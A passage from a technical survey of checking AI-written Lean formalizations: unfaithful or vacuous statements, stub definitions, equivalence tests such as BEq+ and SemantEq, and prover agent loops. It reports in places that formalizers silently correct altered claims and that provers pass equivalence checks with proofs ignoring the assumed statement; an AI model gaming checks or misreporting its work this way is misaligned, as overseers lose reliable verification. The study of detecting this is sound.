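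An added hypothesis leaves the theorem true but makes it cover fewer cases. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found competition problems about all real numbers whose formal versions covered only the non-negative ones.

In the extreme case, nothing satisfies the hypotheses, and the theorem is vacuously true. *Lecture 6* starts from "every prime greater than 2 is odd" and replaces the hypothesis p > 2 with p = 4. No prime equals 4, so Lean accepts a proof, and the same proof works for any conclusion `Q` whatever:

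```lean
example (Q : Prop) (n : ℕ) (hn : n.Prime) (h4 : n = 4) : Q := by
  subst h4
  norm_num at hn
```

`subst` replaces n with 4 everywhere, and the arithmetic tactic `norm_num` finds that "4 is prime" is false, which finishes the proof.

Contradictory hypotheses are harder to spot in real formalizations. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) had agents formalize a standard reference work on mathematical functions. One entry lists the zeros of the Fresnel integral in one quarter of the complex plane by increasing absolute value, but the Lean version ordered them by increasing real part. The function's symmetry gives it zeros with arbitrarily small positive real parts, so none has the smallest real part and none can come first in the list. The hypotheses therefore contradicted each other, and the proof still compiled.

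The formal statement can also have a weaker conclusion than the original claim. A reader in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) examined a benchmark problem about infinitely many fractions p/q that approximate a number closely. The formal version required a fraction for each natural number n but didn't require the fractions to differ, so a single good fraction could serve for every n.

Finally, a definition may not capture the intended object. Another output in *Beyond Compilation* concerned functions that send every loop in a region to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing 0. The Lean condition never used the original loop and required only that some suitable loop exist. A loop that stays at one point always qualifies, so every function met the condition.

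### A zeta function that was always zero

In May 2025, a post on the Lean community's chat announced a full formalization, "verified without sorry", of a condition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, then an open problem, is about the zeta function, which takes and returns complex numbers. It states that every zero of this function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part exactly 1/2.

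The thread, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025), shows how quickly readers found the trouble. Five minutes after the announcement, Michael Rothgang pointed out that the code contained a stub, a temporary stand-in, which defined the zeta function as 0 everywhere. A second stub replaced a related factor with the constant 1. The code also used `admit`, another name for `sorry`. A reply stated that the current version had proper definitions, but Johan Commelin pointed to a file in that version and remarked that it should be very easy to prove the Riemann hypothesis false from what it contained. With the stub, it takes a few lines:

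```lean
noncomputable def zeta (_s : ℂ) : ℂ := 0

example : ¬ ∀ s : ℂ, zeta s = 0 → 0 < s.re → s.re < 1 → s.re = 1 / 2 := by
  intro h
  have h' := h ⟨1 / 4, 0⟩ rfl (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
  norm_num at h'
```

Here `s.re` is the real part of s, and `⟨1 / 4, 0⟩` is 1/4 as a complex number. The stub is 0 everywhere, including at 1/4, so the hypothesis would imply that 1/4 equals 1/2.

`#print axioms` reveals `admit` but not a stub, because a definition is not an axiom. Someone could remove every `admit` and fully prove a theorem about the stub without showing anything about the Riemann hypothesis. A cleaned-up upload came with the assurance that it built without errors, but Rothgang found that it lacked necessary files and did not list Mathlib as a dependency, and that the build command did essentially nothing.

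A thread from three weeks earlier, *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Logan, 2025), contains two more attempts that failed to prove the intended claim. The first version ended with a `def` that named a proposition but did not prove it. The proposition was also wrong, since it concerned certain zeros on the line where the real part is 1/2 and did not exclude zeros elsewhere. A later version ended with a theorem that was named as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but whose statement was `True`.

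### Guidelines for claiming a proof

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* sets out five conditions for anyone who claims a proof:

1. The code belongs to a properly configured Lean project, which records the versions of Lean and Mathlib it needs. A lone file may compile on one computer and fail on another.
2. The project compiles, so the command `lake build` finishes without errors.
3. That command really does check the file with the main theorem.
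4. `#print axioms` lists nothing beyond the three standard axioms.
5. The work proves what its author claims it proves.

Software can check most of these conditions, but a person has to check the fifth, that the formal statement matches the claim. An author can state 2 + 2 = 5 and name the statement without proving it, or give the name `TheRiemannHypothesis` to something else. Lean's syntax is flexible enough to let an author redefine the natural numbers and then prove a statement that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathlib has statements of that theorem and the Riemann hypothesis that its maintainers have checked. For a result that Mathlib does not state, the guidelines require that a Lean expert be able to confirm the match.

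### How often translations go wrong

*Ground False* (2026) audited ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate theorems. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 statements by hand, each the main result of a recent paper. They reviewed the statements thoroughly, then had AI models audit them. In *From 67% to 97%*, igorrivin (2026) tested Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, on problems from a classic analysis text. The table adds counts from two works already mentioned.

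| Formal statements | Who judged them | Unfaithful or defective |
|---|---|---|
| 367 in ProofNet (*Ground False*) | Lean checks, a model and people | 204 (56%) |
| 617 from research formalization projects (Mei and Douglas) | experts, who read only those that automatic checks had flagged | at least 205 (33%) |
| 50 written and reviewed by experts (Browning and colleagues) | AI models, with people confirming | 11 (22%) |
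| 198 compiling outputs of a GPT-5.2 agent (*Beyond Compilation*) | three reviewers, who read those that model judges had rejected | at least 54 (27%) |
| 53 compiling outputs of Aristotle (*Beyond Compilation*) | three reviewers | 6 (11%) |
| 823 outputs of Aristotle (igorrivin) | not stated | about 33% |

The last row deserves the least weight because its author was promoting a rival system and did not name the judge. The reviewers in *Beyond Compilation* also found far fewer errors in Aristotle's work, though on a small sample of different problems. The failures igorrivin describes are still useful examples. One problem was to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can weigh any whole number in exactly one way, using both pans of a balance. Aristotle proved that there is a way but not that there is only one.

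The same audit method put the share of unfaithful statements in six benchmarks besides ProofNet at between 4.8% and 60.0%, and *Ground False* attributes most of that spread to how carefully people curated each collection. Of the 204 bad ProofNet statements, 104 were false, so no prover could have proved them.

The third row is probably the most sobering. Specialists worked on its 50 statements over ten months with the papers in front of them, and the AI audits still found mistakes in 11, which the specialists fixed before release. In seven other cases, the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false as printed. One theorem bounds a positive quantity using the logarithm of a number ℓ, and fails when ℓ = 1 because the logarithm is then 0. Browning and colleagues formalized what the mathematicians had evidently meant, and consulted them where that was unclear.

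Newer models make fewer mistakes. *Beyond Compilation* gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one attempt at each of 227 textbook statements. About 95% of their translations compiled, and GPT-5.2, the judge, accepted 83% of each model's translations, compared with 21% of its own. Two other AI systems, one of them running on Opus 5.5, reviewed the 54 rejections more closely and classed only 4 as translation errors. However, nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. In the clearest remaining error, Opus's translation was meant to count the different groups with n elements, but Lean compared them all using the ordinary multiplication on `Fin n`, so the count was always 1.

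The compile rate overstates how much Lean's feedback helps. When the GPT-5.2 agent could read Lean's error messages and repair its drafts, the share that compiled rose by 49 percentage points on average, but statements that the model judges rejected accounted for 22 of those points. Some repairs make a draft compile by dropping part of the claim.

### Reworded and altered claims

Two wordings of one claim should produce equivalent formal statements. An early test, *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (Moore and Shah, 2025), had models write the paraphrases, so one paraphrase could change several features of the wording at once. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (Feng, Lou and Sharma, 2026) instead used 60 fixed rules that each change one feature, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever". Across seven models,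 only 19% to 56% of the pairs of wordings produced equivalent formal statements.

These mismatches are less serious than they sound, because in most of the pairs at least one version did not compile, and Lean reports that at once. Often the model had invented a Mathlib name or written malformed code. When both versions compiled, they were usually equivalent, so the rewording seldom changed the meaning. The models also predate the ones that now compile about 95% of textbook statements.

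A formalizer that corrects the claim without reporting it is more dangerous. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) changed a single number, symbol or step in competition problems and their proofs, often making them wrong, and asked seven models to translate the result. One altered proof rewrote 4 as 5², but the model's Lean code rewrote it as 2². When a number or symbol in the proof was changed, five of the models kept the change in about 6% of the cases where a judge could tell. The other two, which were built for translating proofs, kept it in 42% and 26%. Models followed changes to the theorem statement more often, but Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original in roughly three quarters or more of cases.

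Checking whether a model's claim is right requires a formalizer that preserves any errors in the claim. If the formalizer corrects the claim first, Lean will confirm a true theorem that differs from the claim, and the mistake will go unnoticed.

### Ways to check a translation

If a trusted formal version of the claim exists, a prover can compare the new statement with it. Usually there isn't one, so someone has to judge the translation directly.

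Even people who know both the subject and Lean disagree when they judge formal statements. In *Beyond Compilation*, pairs of reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time on the outputs that GPT-5.2 had rejected. Three reviewers gave the matrix statement described earlier grades of 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Lean also confirmed errors in two outputs that most reviewers had passed, one of which was missing the hypothesis a ≤ b.

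Back-translation lets people who don't read Lean compare a formal statement with the original claim. One model translates the formal statement into English, and a second compares that English with the claim. Mei and Douglas remove the comments from the Lean code first, so that the translator has to work from the code itself. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) adds another step, formalizing the English again and comparing the two formal versions to find where the meaning changed. But a difference in meaning can be hard to see in the English. A back-translation of the false subtraction claim would probably read "for all natural numbers a and b, a − b + b = a", which looks correct unless the reader remembers that Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 when b is larger than a.

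Ospanov and colleagues measured how lenient a back-translation check can be. They gave Herald, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, up to 128 attempts at each problem. An automated judge using back-translation passed 97.5% of the results, while people passed 62.7%. For another model, Kimina, the judge passed 98.4% and people passed 90.6%. With a single attempt per problem, the judge was stricter than people on Kimina's output, passing 59% while people passed 88%. A likely explanation is that more attempts give the judge more chances to accept a mistranslation, so a problem that the model nearly always mistranslates can still pass.

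Other checks test the statement itself. A sanity lemma is a small theorem that ought to hold if the translation is right. For example, the zeta function at 2 equals π²/6, which Mathlib proves for its own zeta function and which the stub fails immediately. Another useful lemma shows that something satisfies the hypotheses:

```lean
example : ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ 2 < p := ⟨3, by norm_num⟩
```

This rules out vacuity but tests only the prime 3. The theorem could still omit most other primes, since sanity lemmas catch only the errors that someone thought to test for.

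Mei and Douglas automate two tests of this kind. The numerical check evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points. It refuted one textbook claim, a bound on power series that fails for e^z, after every model judge had correctly approved the Lean version as a faithful translation. The check can miss a wrong domain if none of its sample points falls where the two versions differ. The vacuity check replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary proposition, as in the `Q` example above, and tests whether the proof still compiles. Only this check caught the Fresnel error. It needs a finished proof, and it can miss contradictory hypotheses if the proof doesn't use the contradiction.

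Model judges can assess any statement, but they both miss errors and raise false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, when searching 92 benchmark problems for six kinds of defect, caught 91% of the known defects, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports a manual check of 50 verdicts by Claude Opus 4.5, which found 6 missed errors and false alarms about logically equivalent statements.

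How much a rejection means also depends on the model under review. Suppose a fraction e of its translations are unfaithful, and the judge accepts a fraction m of the unfaithful ones and rejects a fraction f of the faithful ones. *Beyond Compilation* gives the share of rejections that are real errors as

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Suppose a judge accepts 10% of unfaithful translations and rejects 10% of faithful ones. Then 79% of its rejections are real errors for a model that is wrong 30% of the time, but only 8% are for a model that is wrong 1% of the time. So as translators improve, an unchanged judge's rejections become mostly false alarms. Its approvals become more reliable, with about 4.5% of accepted translations unfaithful for the weaker model and about 0.1% for the stronger one.

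Combining checks lets fewer wrong statements through but flags more correct ones. On a test set drawn from their reference work and including planted errors, Mei and Douglas found that 15.7% of the statements GPT-5.5 accepted were wrong. Adding back-translation and the two automatic tests cut this to 4.8%, but also raised the share of correct statements flagged from 18% to 45%.

An unexpectedly easy proof is also a warning that the formal statement may be wrong. In November 2025, news spread that the AI system Aristotle had solved problem 124 from the list of open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement. It turned out to be weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found the trivial proof. AI systems now periodically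 attempt the problems in the collection *Formal Conjectures* (2026), partly to expose such mistakes. By October 2026, according to Browning and colleagues, the collection held 3,604 statements and had merged 511 corrections. These attempts expose a wrong statement only when it is easier to settle than the right one, so a wrong statement that is equally hard can stay in the collection indefinitely.

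Some projects are designed with the risk of mistranslation in mind. *OEIS Open* (2026) draws its open problems from conjectures about integer sequences to lower this risk. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes agents that formalize a textbook under a rule that counts a faithful statement as progress even if it has `sorry` in place of its proof. The rule also requires unfaithful statements to be removed, even if they have been proved.

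## Testing whether two formal statements say the same thing

Judging a translation is easier when a trusted formal version of the claim already exists. Lean can then help compare the model's candidate statement with a reference that people have checked. Benchmarks for autoformalization supply such references, and large formalization projects often write the statements of their main results before anyone proves them. Developers use automatic comparisons to score formalizers and, as Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq*, to reward them during training. A model trained this way learns to write wrong statements if the comparison accepts them, and improves less if the comparison rejects valid rewordings.

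### Too strict and too loose

The same claim can be formalized correctly in many ways, with different variable names, hypothesis order, or library definitions, so comparing the text of two statements works badly. Requiring an exact match, as Lean's comparator tool does for a different purpose, would reject almost every valid rewording, and scores based on shared words do not track expert judgment.

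Definitional equality is a little more tolerant:

```lean
example : (1 + 1 = 2) = (2 = 2) := rfl

example (x y z : ℕ) : x + y = z ↔ y + x = z := by
  rw [Nat.add_comm x y]
```

The kernel computes 1 + 1, so it treats the first two statements as the same. It cannot turn x + y into y + x by computing, so proving the second pair equivalent requires the commutative law, a library theorem. A test that allowed only definitional equality would classify x + y = z and y + x = z as different.

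The obvious remedy is to ask for a proof that each statement implies the other. But that test accepts far too much:

```lean
example : Nat.Prime 5 ↔ Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) :=
  ⟨fun _ => irrational_sqrt_two, fun _ => Nat.prime_five⟩
```

As in the earlier example with 2 + 2 = 4 and the primes, neither half of the proof uses its assumption. Any two theorems can be proved equivalent this way. Any two refuted statements can also be proved equivalent, because a false assumption implies anything.

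The trick needs proofs of both statements, so it works on more pairs as provers improve. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, give the example of 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic announced a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, so both statements now have Lean proofs and can be proved equivalent. A model that mistranslated Fermat's Last Theorem as 1 + 1 = 2 could now pass an equivalence test that it would have failed a year earlier. Logical equivalence is most informative for open problems, where the prover cannot settle either statement separately.

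Two statements with different meanings can sometimes be proved from each other just because one of them is easy to prove. Suppose the reference is "a + b = b + a for all a and b" and the candidate is "2 + 3 = 3 + 2". The candidate follows from the reference as a special case, and the reference follows from the candidate because automation can prove the reference without help. To guard against this, the test described in *AIProver* (2026) first checks whether either statement can be proved alone. If so, it generally counts both directions as failed.

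### Restricting the proofs

Most tests still require proofs of both implications but limit the methods a prover may use. These limits are meant to leave the prover able to show that one statement rewords the other, but too weak to prove a substantial theorem from scratch.

The test in ProofBridge is the closest to the plain biconditional. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets up to five attempts to prove "candidate ↔ reference" and is told to use only a few tactics, including `rfl`, `simp` for routine simplification and `ring` for polynomial identities. Lean checks the result.

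One published example shows how much the result depends on the limits placed on the prover. A point with negative coordinates lies 6 units from the x-axis, 15 from the point (8, 3) and √n from the origin, and the reference concludes that n = 52. ProofBridge's own translation drops n and concludes that the distance from the origin is √52, and Gemini proved the two equivalent. Gemini found no such proof for another model's translation, which makes n a natural number instead of a non-negative real and assumes that suitable x and y exist. The difference that matters is the type of n. Jana and colleagues blame the "there exist", but "if some x and y meet the conditions, then n = 52" is logically the same as "for all x and y that meet the conditions, n = 52". Since this translation and the reference are both true, a prover without limits could prove them equivalent as well. The proof printed for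 the accepted pair also breaks the stated rules by giving `simp` extra facts to use.

*Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called BEq (Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence), which extends definitional equality with a limited set of transformations. To test one direction, the program writes a Lean file that states one theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof and sets the other as the goal. The tactic `exact?` then searches the library and the file for a result that proves the goal. If `exact?` fails, a language model tries combinations of eleven permitted tactics. BEq accepts a proof only if its text contains the name of the assumed theorem.

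A test's precision is the share of the pairs it accepts that are equivalent, and its recall is the share of equivalent pairs that it accepts. Liu and colleagues report a precision of 100% for their test, compared with 70.6% for the measure they tested it against.

A test that relies on a language model can give different answers on different runs. BEq+, which Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) describe in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, replaces the model with three fixed strategies:

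1. Run `exact?`, and accept only if it settles the goal by using the other statement.
2. Match the goal's conclusion against the other statement's conclusion, then prove whatever hypotheses and differences remain with a fixed list of tactics.
3. Derive the other statement's conclusion as an intermediate fact, then try to reach the goal from it with a similar list.

*ITPEval* (2026), a benchmark for translation between proof assistants, replaces BEq's model with fixed tactics for the same reason.

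To measure BEq+, Poiroux and colleagues released ProofNetVerif, which contains 3,752 model-written translations of undergraduate exercises. Each comes with the original English, a reference statement and a human judgment of whether the translation is faithful, which 1,142 are. BEq+ reached 98.0% precision and 48.3% recall, while the first strategy alone had 100% precision and 30.9% recall. BEq+'s recall fell from 62.5% for the shortest third of the reference statements to 29.6% for the longest third.

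### When a proof mentions a statement without using it

BEq+ still accepts some pairs that it should reject. In one such pair from ProofNetVerif, the reference states that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space lie inside disjoint open sets. The candidate states that two closed sets with an empty intersection are disjoint, which just restates the definition of "disjoint".

In the BEq+ proof of the reference from the candidate, the candidate does not occur in the proof term. The script appears to use it to show that the sets are disjoint, but Lean takes that fact from the reference's own assumptions. A Mathlib theorem then supplies all the topology. In the other direction, the proof does apply the reference, but only after showing that the sets are disjoint, which was the goal. So a proof may not need a statement even if the script names it or the proof term contains it.

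Yu and colleagues collected 50 pairs of unrelated theorems, such as "n · 1 = n" for natural numbers and "s = s" for text strings. BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of them as equivalent, depending on its settings. Such false acceptances are rare among real translations, but a stronger prover produces more of them. Of the 2,236 ProofNetVerif pairs that people had labelled non-equivalent, BEq+ wrongly accepted 2 with its standard tactics and 16 with GPT-5.6 Luna writing the proofs. The stronger prover also recognized more of the equivalent pairs, so weakening it to avoid false acceptances would mean missing some of those.

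### Four allowed steps

SemantEq puts the limit on the proof instead of the prover. It treats two statements as equivalent when a chain of allowed steps leads from each to the other. There are four kinds of step:

1. Logical rearrangement reorders or regroups a statement but keeps its basic equations and predicates. "V is open and x is in V" can become "x is in V and V is open", and "if P then Q" can become "if not Q then not P".
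2. Bridge rewriting replaces one side of a library equation or biconditional with the other side. Li and colleagues call such a library theorem a bridge.
3. A change of variables replaces a variable under "for all" with a particular term, or adds a new variable that the statement does not use.
4. Structural weakening drops part of an "and", adds an alternative with "or", replaces a particular object with "there exists", or adds a hypothesis. It can also remove a hypothesis that the others already imply.

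Rearrangement and bridge rewriting can be undone. The other two may lose information, for example when "for every n" becomes "for n = 5", so SemantEq requires a second chain back to the original statement.

None of these steps allows a proof of the goal that ignores the assumption. For example, Li and colleagues show that without bridges no chain leads from "0 ≤ x for every natural number x" to the same statement with "and x = x for every x" added. The added part is true, but rearrangement cannot introduce a new equation, and weakening can only remove claims. They also prove that any two statements related by SemantEq are logically equivalent.

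### One pair, step by step

A problem from the 1996 USA Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that the average of the 90 numbers 2 sin 2°, 4 sin 4°, …, 180 sin 180° is 1/tan 1°. The reference multiplies the whole sum by 1/90. The candidate divides each term by 90 before adding. Write f(n) for the terms, numbered from 0 to 89, and c for 1/tan 1°. The chain has two steps:

- The reference is (1/90) · Σ f(n) = c. The bridge `one_div_mul_eq_div`, which states that (1/a) · b = b/a, turns it into (Σ f(n)) / 90 = c.
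- The bridge `Finset.sum_div`, which distributes a division over a sum, turns that into Σ (f(n)/90) = c, which is the candidate.

Using the same two equations from right to left leads back to the reference. In Lean:

```lean
example (f : ℕ → ℝ) (c : ℝ) :
    (1 / 90 : ℝ) * ∑ n ∈ Finset.range 90, f n = c ↔
      ∑ n ∈ Finset.range 90, f n / 90 = c := by
  rw [one_div_mul_eq_div, Finset.sum_div]
```

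`Finset.range 90` is the set of numbers from 0 to 89. The two rewrites make the left side of the `↔` identical to the right side, and `rw` then closes the goal. The proof works for any f and c, so it uses no trigonometry. It would work equally well if the olympiad claim were false, as a test of meaning should.

SemantEq's search program finds this chain if allowed to use two bridges in a row, but by default it tries only one. The candidate here is a simplified version of what a model wrote. The model had also renumbered the terms of the sum, and the search did not settle whether that pair was equivalent.

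### Inspecting the proof term

The search program, SemantEq-Eval, uses no language model and takes a median of two seconds per pair on a laptop. It looks for chains with Lean's own automation, which may build a proof in unexpected ways, so it also runs four checks:

- Before searching, it tests whether some part of the goal is provable without the other statement. This rejects "√2 is irrational" against "√2 is irrational and 2 + 2 = 4".
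- It goes through the finished proof term and rejects library facts that are neither bridges nor on a short list of harmless exceptions.
- It rejects proofs that derive a contradiction and then conclude the goal from it. Otherwise "some n is both even and not even" would match any other impossible claim.
- It repeats the final transformation without the other statement and rejects the proof if the goal still closes.

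Li and colleagues tested these checks on 100 non-equivalent pairs. The program accepted none of the pairs with all four checks in place and 35 with all four removed, while BEq+ accepted 54. These results do not show how often such errors occur in practice, because the set is deliberately unfavourable to BEq+. It includes all ten pairs that BEq+ had wrongly accepted on the benchmark and 50 pairs built around known weaknesses.

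More computing time hardly helps the search. On a set of 407 equivalent pairs, using 8.9 times as much raised recall from 65.4% to 66.1%. Proving many of the missed pairs equivalent requires constructing a new object or proving a new equation, and the search does neither.

A language model can do both. The second program, SemantEq-ProofAudit, therefore decides which model-written proofs to accept by examining how each fact is used in the proof term. It allows a proof to use a library equation to rewrite the assumed statement into the goal, but not to prove the goal directly.

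One rejected proof shows why this matters. The reference states that the centre of a product of two groups, meaning the elements that commute with everything, is isomorphic to the product of their centres. The candidate states that the two are equal as sets. GPT-5.6 Sol "derived" the candidate from the reference in two lines:

```lean
  rcases exercise_2_8_6_assumed (G := G) (H := H) with ⟨_e⟩
  exact Set.center_prod
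```

The first line extracts the isomorphism from the reference and names it `_e`. The second line doesn't use `_e` and instead cites a Mathlib theorem identical to the candidate. The proof would still compile without its first line. Lean accepts the proof, but the audit rejects it.

### Results on ProofNetVerif

Li and colleagues compared SemantEq-Eval with BEq+ on the 1,303 pairs in the test portion of ProofNetVerif that compile in a recent version of Lean. They also reviewed the pairs labelled equivalent and changed 102 of those labels to non-equivalent. The table gives results under both the original and the revised labels.

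| | Precision, original labels | Recall, original labels | Precision, revised labels | Recall, revised labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemantEq-Eval | 100% | 51.4% | 100% | 65.6% |
| BEq+ | 96.6% | 48.8% | 95.8% | 61.8% |

The search accepted 242 pairs, all correctly, while BEq+ accepted 238, 8 or 10 of them wrongly. Either way, the search does slightly better. SemantEq-Eval is not infallible. Li and colleagues know of one false acceptance in the benchmark's other portion. In that case, the search filled a gap in the proof with a structure that the goal does not have.

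The experiment with model-written proofs used 511 pairs, 407 equivalent and 104 not. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to prove both directions of each pair under four different prompts. When told to write the shortest proof that compiles, it proved both directions for 43 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. When given no conditions beyond correctness, it did so for 45. With either prompt, a test that checked only whether the proofs compile would have accepted about two in five of the wrong translations.

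The audit accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs under any prompt. It accepted 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs (81.1%) when the prompt asked the model to derive the goal from the assumed statement, compared with 266 for the search and 245 for BEq+. It still accepted 309 when the prompt asked for the shortest proof. A stronger prover therefore raised recall without any false acceptances.

However, the perfect score on the 104 pairs is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of these pairs were originally labelled "equivalent", and 88 of them were reviewed because SemantEq had failed to accept them. Any pair that the audit accepted would not have entered the list by that route. People made every final decision, but they saw mainly pairs on which the programs had already returned a negative verdict. The 832 pairs that the benchmark had labelled non-equivalent from the start were a fairer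 test of the search, which accepted none of them. Nobody reported running the model and the audit on those pairs.

### Where to draw the line

People also disagree about which statements say the same thing. Yu and colleagues reviewed 1,127 ProofNetVerif pairs labeled "equivalent" and disputed the label on 340. Part of the disagreement arises because the original annotators judged whether a candidate was faithful to the English, while Li and colleagues judged whether it made the same claim as the reference. In one exercise from a classic analysis text, the reference covers partially ordered sets, in which some elements may not be comparable. The candidate covers only totally ordered sets, which is closer to what the textbook means, so it is faithful to the exercise but not equivalent to the reference.

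A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad is harder to classify. It asks for all functions on the positive real numbers that satisfy certain conditions. The reference uses a type that contains only positive reals, so its functions automatically have positive values. The candidate uses all real numbers and lists positivity among the conditions. A handwritten Lean proof shows that the two are logically equivalent, and most mathematicians would probably call them the same problem. The audit rejected the pair because the candidate includes the claim that every solution is positive, which is absent from the reference. Li and colleagues accepted this result and changed the label. When they made positivity a hypothesis instead, the audit accepted both directions.

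ACE, a program by Yu and colleagues, matches the variables of the two statements, then requires their hypotheses to be equivalent and their conclusions to be equivalent. For statements without hypotheses, it compares the corresponding sides of their equations or inequalities. It accepted none of the 50 unrelated pairs that BEq+ wrongly accepted, but it rejects some rewordings that SemantEq's definition allows. "If P then Q" does not match "if not Q then not P", because the hypothesis and the conclusion have changed places, and a < b does not match a + 1 < b + 1.

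ACE's definition, too, only partly solves the original problem. It counts "if x > 0 then x + 0 = x" and "if x > 0 then x · 1 = x" as the same statement. Their hypotheses are identical, and their conclusions are equivalent because both are always true.

### What a verdict leaves open

If the reference contains a mistake, all these tests accept a candidate that repeats it and reject one that corrects it. Poiroux and colleagues found errors in 118 of the 371 references in the Lean 4 versions of ProofNet and had to repair them before using the benchmark. People therefore still need to judge whether each reference is a correct translation, but only once.

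A rejection does not show that two statements differ. Even with the best prompt, SemantEq rejected 77 of the 407 equivalent pairs. In 20 of these, at least one direction had no working proof, and in the other 57, a proof compiled but failed the audit. Lean can sometimes prove that two statements are not equivalent. For example, the claim that a − b + b = a is true for integers and false for natural numbers, so the two versions are provably not equivalent. But if both statements are theorems, they are provably equivalent, so this method cannot show that they differ.

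For this reason, ACE reports each pair of statements as equivalent, inequivalent or inconclusive. It reports "inequivalent" only after ruling out every permitted way of matching the statements, but that verdict still depends on ACE's own strict definition of equivalence. ACE reported "inequivalent" for about 32% of the 787 pairs that Yu and colleagues themselves judged equivalent.

SemantEq's verdicts also depend on what Mathlib contains. SemantEq treats every Mathlib theorem that concludes with an equation or a biconditional as a bridge between statements, assuming that mathematicians regard the theorem's two sides as ways of writing the same thing. This assumption is reasonable for (1/a) · b = b/a but less so for a deep theorem that happens to be a biconditional, and each such theorem added to Mathlib can lead SemantEq to count more statements as equivalent. If Mathlib lacks a useful equation,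 SemantEq may fail to match two statements that are plain rewordings of each other.

Taken literally, the definition even makes some theorems equivalent to trivial statements. The commutative law a + b = b + a is itself a bridge, and using it to rewrite its own left side gives b + a = b + a. The same step leads back, so the definition treats the two as equivalent. To prevent this, SemantEq-Eval checks, before it searches, whether part of the goal can be proved without the other statement. SemantEq-ProofAudit has no such check and examines only how the proof it receives uses the other statement. Lean's kernel checks a proof in each direction, but this guarantees only that the two statements imply each other. An acceptance by SemantEq therefore also depends on a separate program's analysis of those proofs.

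## Searching for a proof or a counterexample

Once a claim has a formal statement, a proof of either the statement or its negation settles it. Language models now do much of the proving, often succeeding after Lean has rejected many attempts.

### The propose-and-check loop

The search usually starts from a file containing the formal statement with `sorry` in place of its proof. A model writes a candidate proof and runs Lean on it. If the proof fails, Lean returns the position of the error and often the remaining goal there, with the available hypotheses. The model uses this information to write another version.

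Suppose the statement is that n² + n is even for every natural number n. A model might first try `by omega`, which fails because `omega` handles only linear arithmetic. It might then factor the expression and stop, and Lean would report an unsolved goal, `Even (n * (n + 1))`. This error is useful, because searching Mathlib for that pattern turns up a lemma with exactly this conclusion. The next version compiles:

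```lean
example (n : ℕ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
  rw [show n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) by ring]
  exact Nat.even_mul_succ_self n
```

Harder proofs take many more rounds, so the system has to carry information from one round to the next. The agent in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) gives each new attempt the last attempt's reasoning and code, Lean's feedback, and the context from earlier attempts. A separate model then checks that the agent has not changed the theorem statement and that no `sorry` or `admit` remains in the proof.

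The loop ends when Lean accepts a proof or when the budget of time, money or attempts runs out. It can also end with evidence that the statement is false. The agents in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* report PROVED, PARTIAL or FALSE, and look for a counterexample when the search for a proof stalls. If they find one, the statement is sent back to be compared with the textbook, since the translation may be wrong.

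Without such a rule, an agent can spend a long time on an impossible task. *AI4SLT* (2026), which built a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three false statements that had passed several rounds of the AI's own review. One bounded an integral by the area of a rectangle, which works for monotone functions, but this function wasn't monotone. The agent kept leaving `sorry` in the proofs and proposing increasingly drastic rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends rechecking the statement when a `sorry` persists.

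### Success rates and costs

Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) measures the loop on 100 private problems from graduate-level textbooks and qualifying exams. Experts wrote and reviewed the Lean statements. A model receives the problem in English and in Lean, without an informal proof, and has 40 turns in which to search Mathlib and run code. It may submit one proof. These are some of the results from 29 October 2026, with costs and times averaged over all the problems:

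| System | Problems proved | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | $0.56 | 5 min 48 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | $0.96 | 5 min 51 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | $2.70 | 7 min 58 s |
| Aleph Prover | 100% | $9.35 | 18 min 28 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | $0.23 | 4 min 45 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | $1.44 | 8 min 40 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February) | 26% | $0.78 | 14 min 49 s |
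| DeepSeek V4 | 16% | $0.14 | 7 min 3 s |

Aleph Prover, a specialized system from the company Logical Intelligence, ran under looser rules. It could write separate helper lemmas and spend up to $500 and 24 hours on a problem. It spent $113 on one theorem in algebraic geometry.

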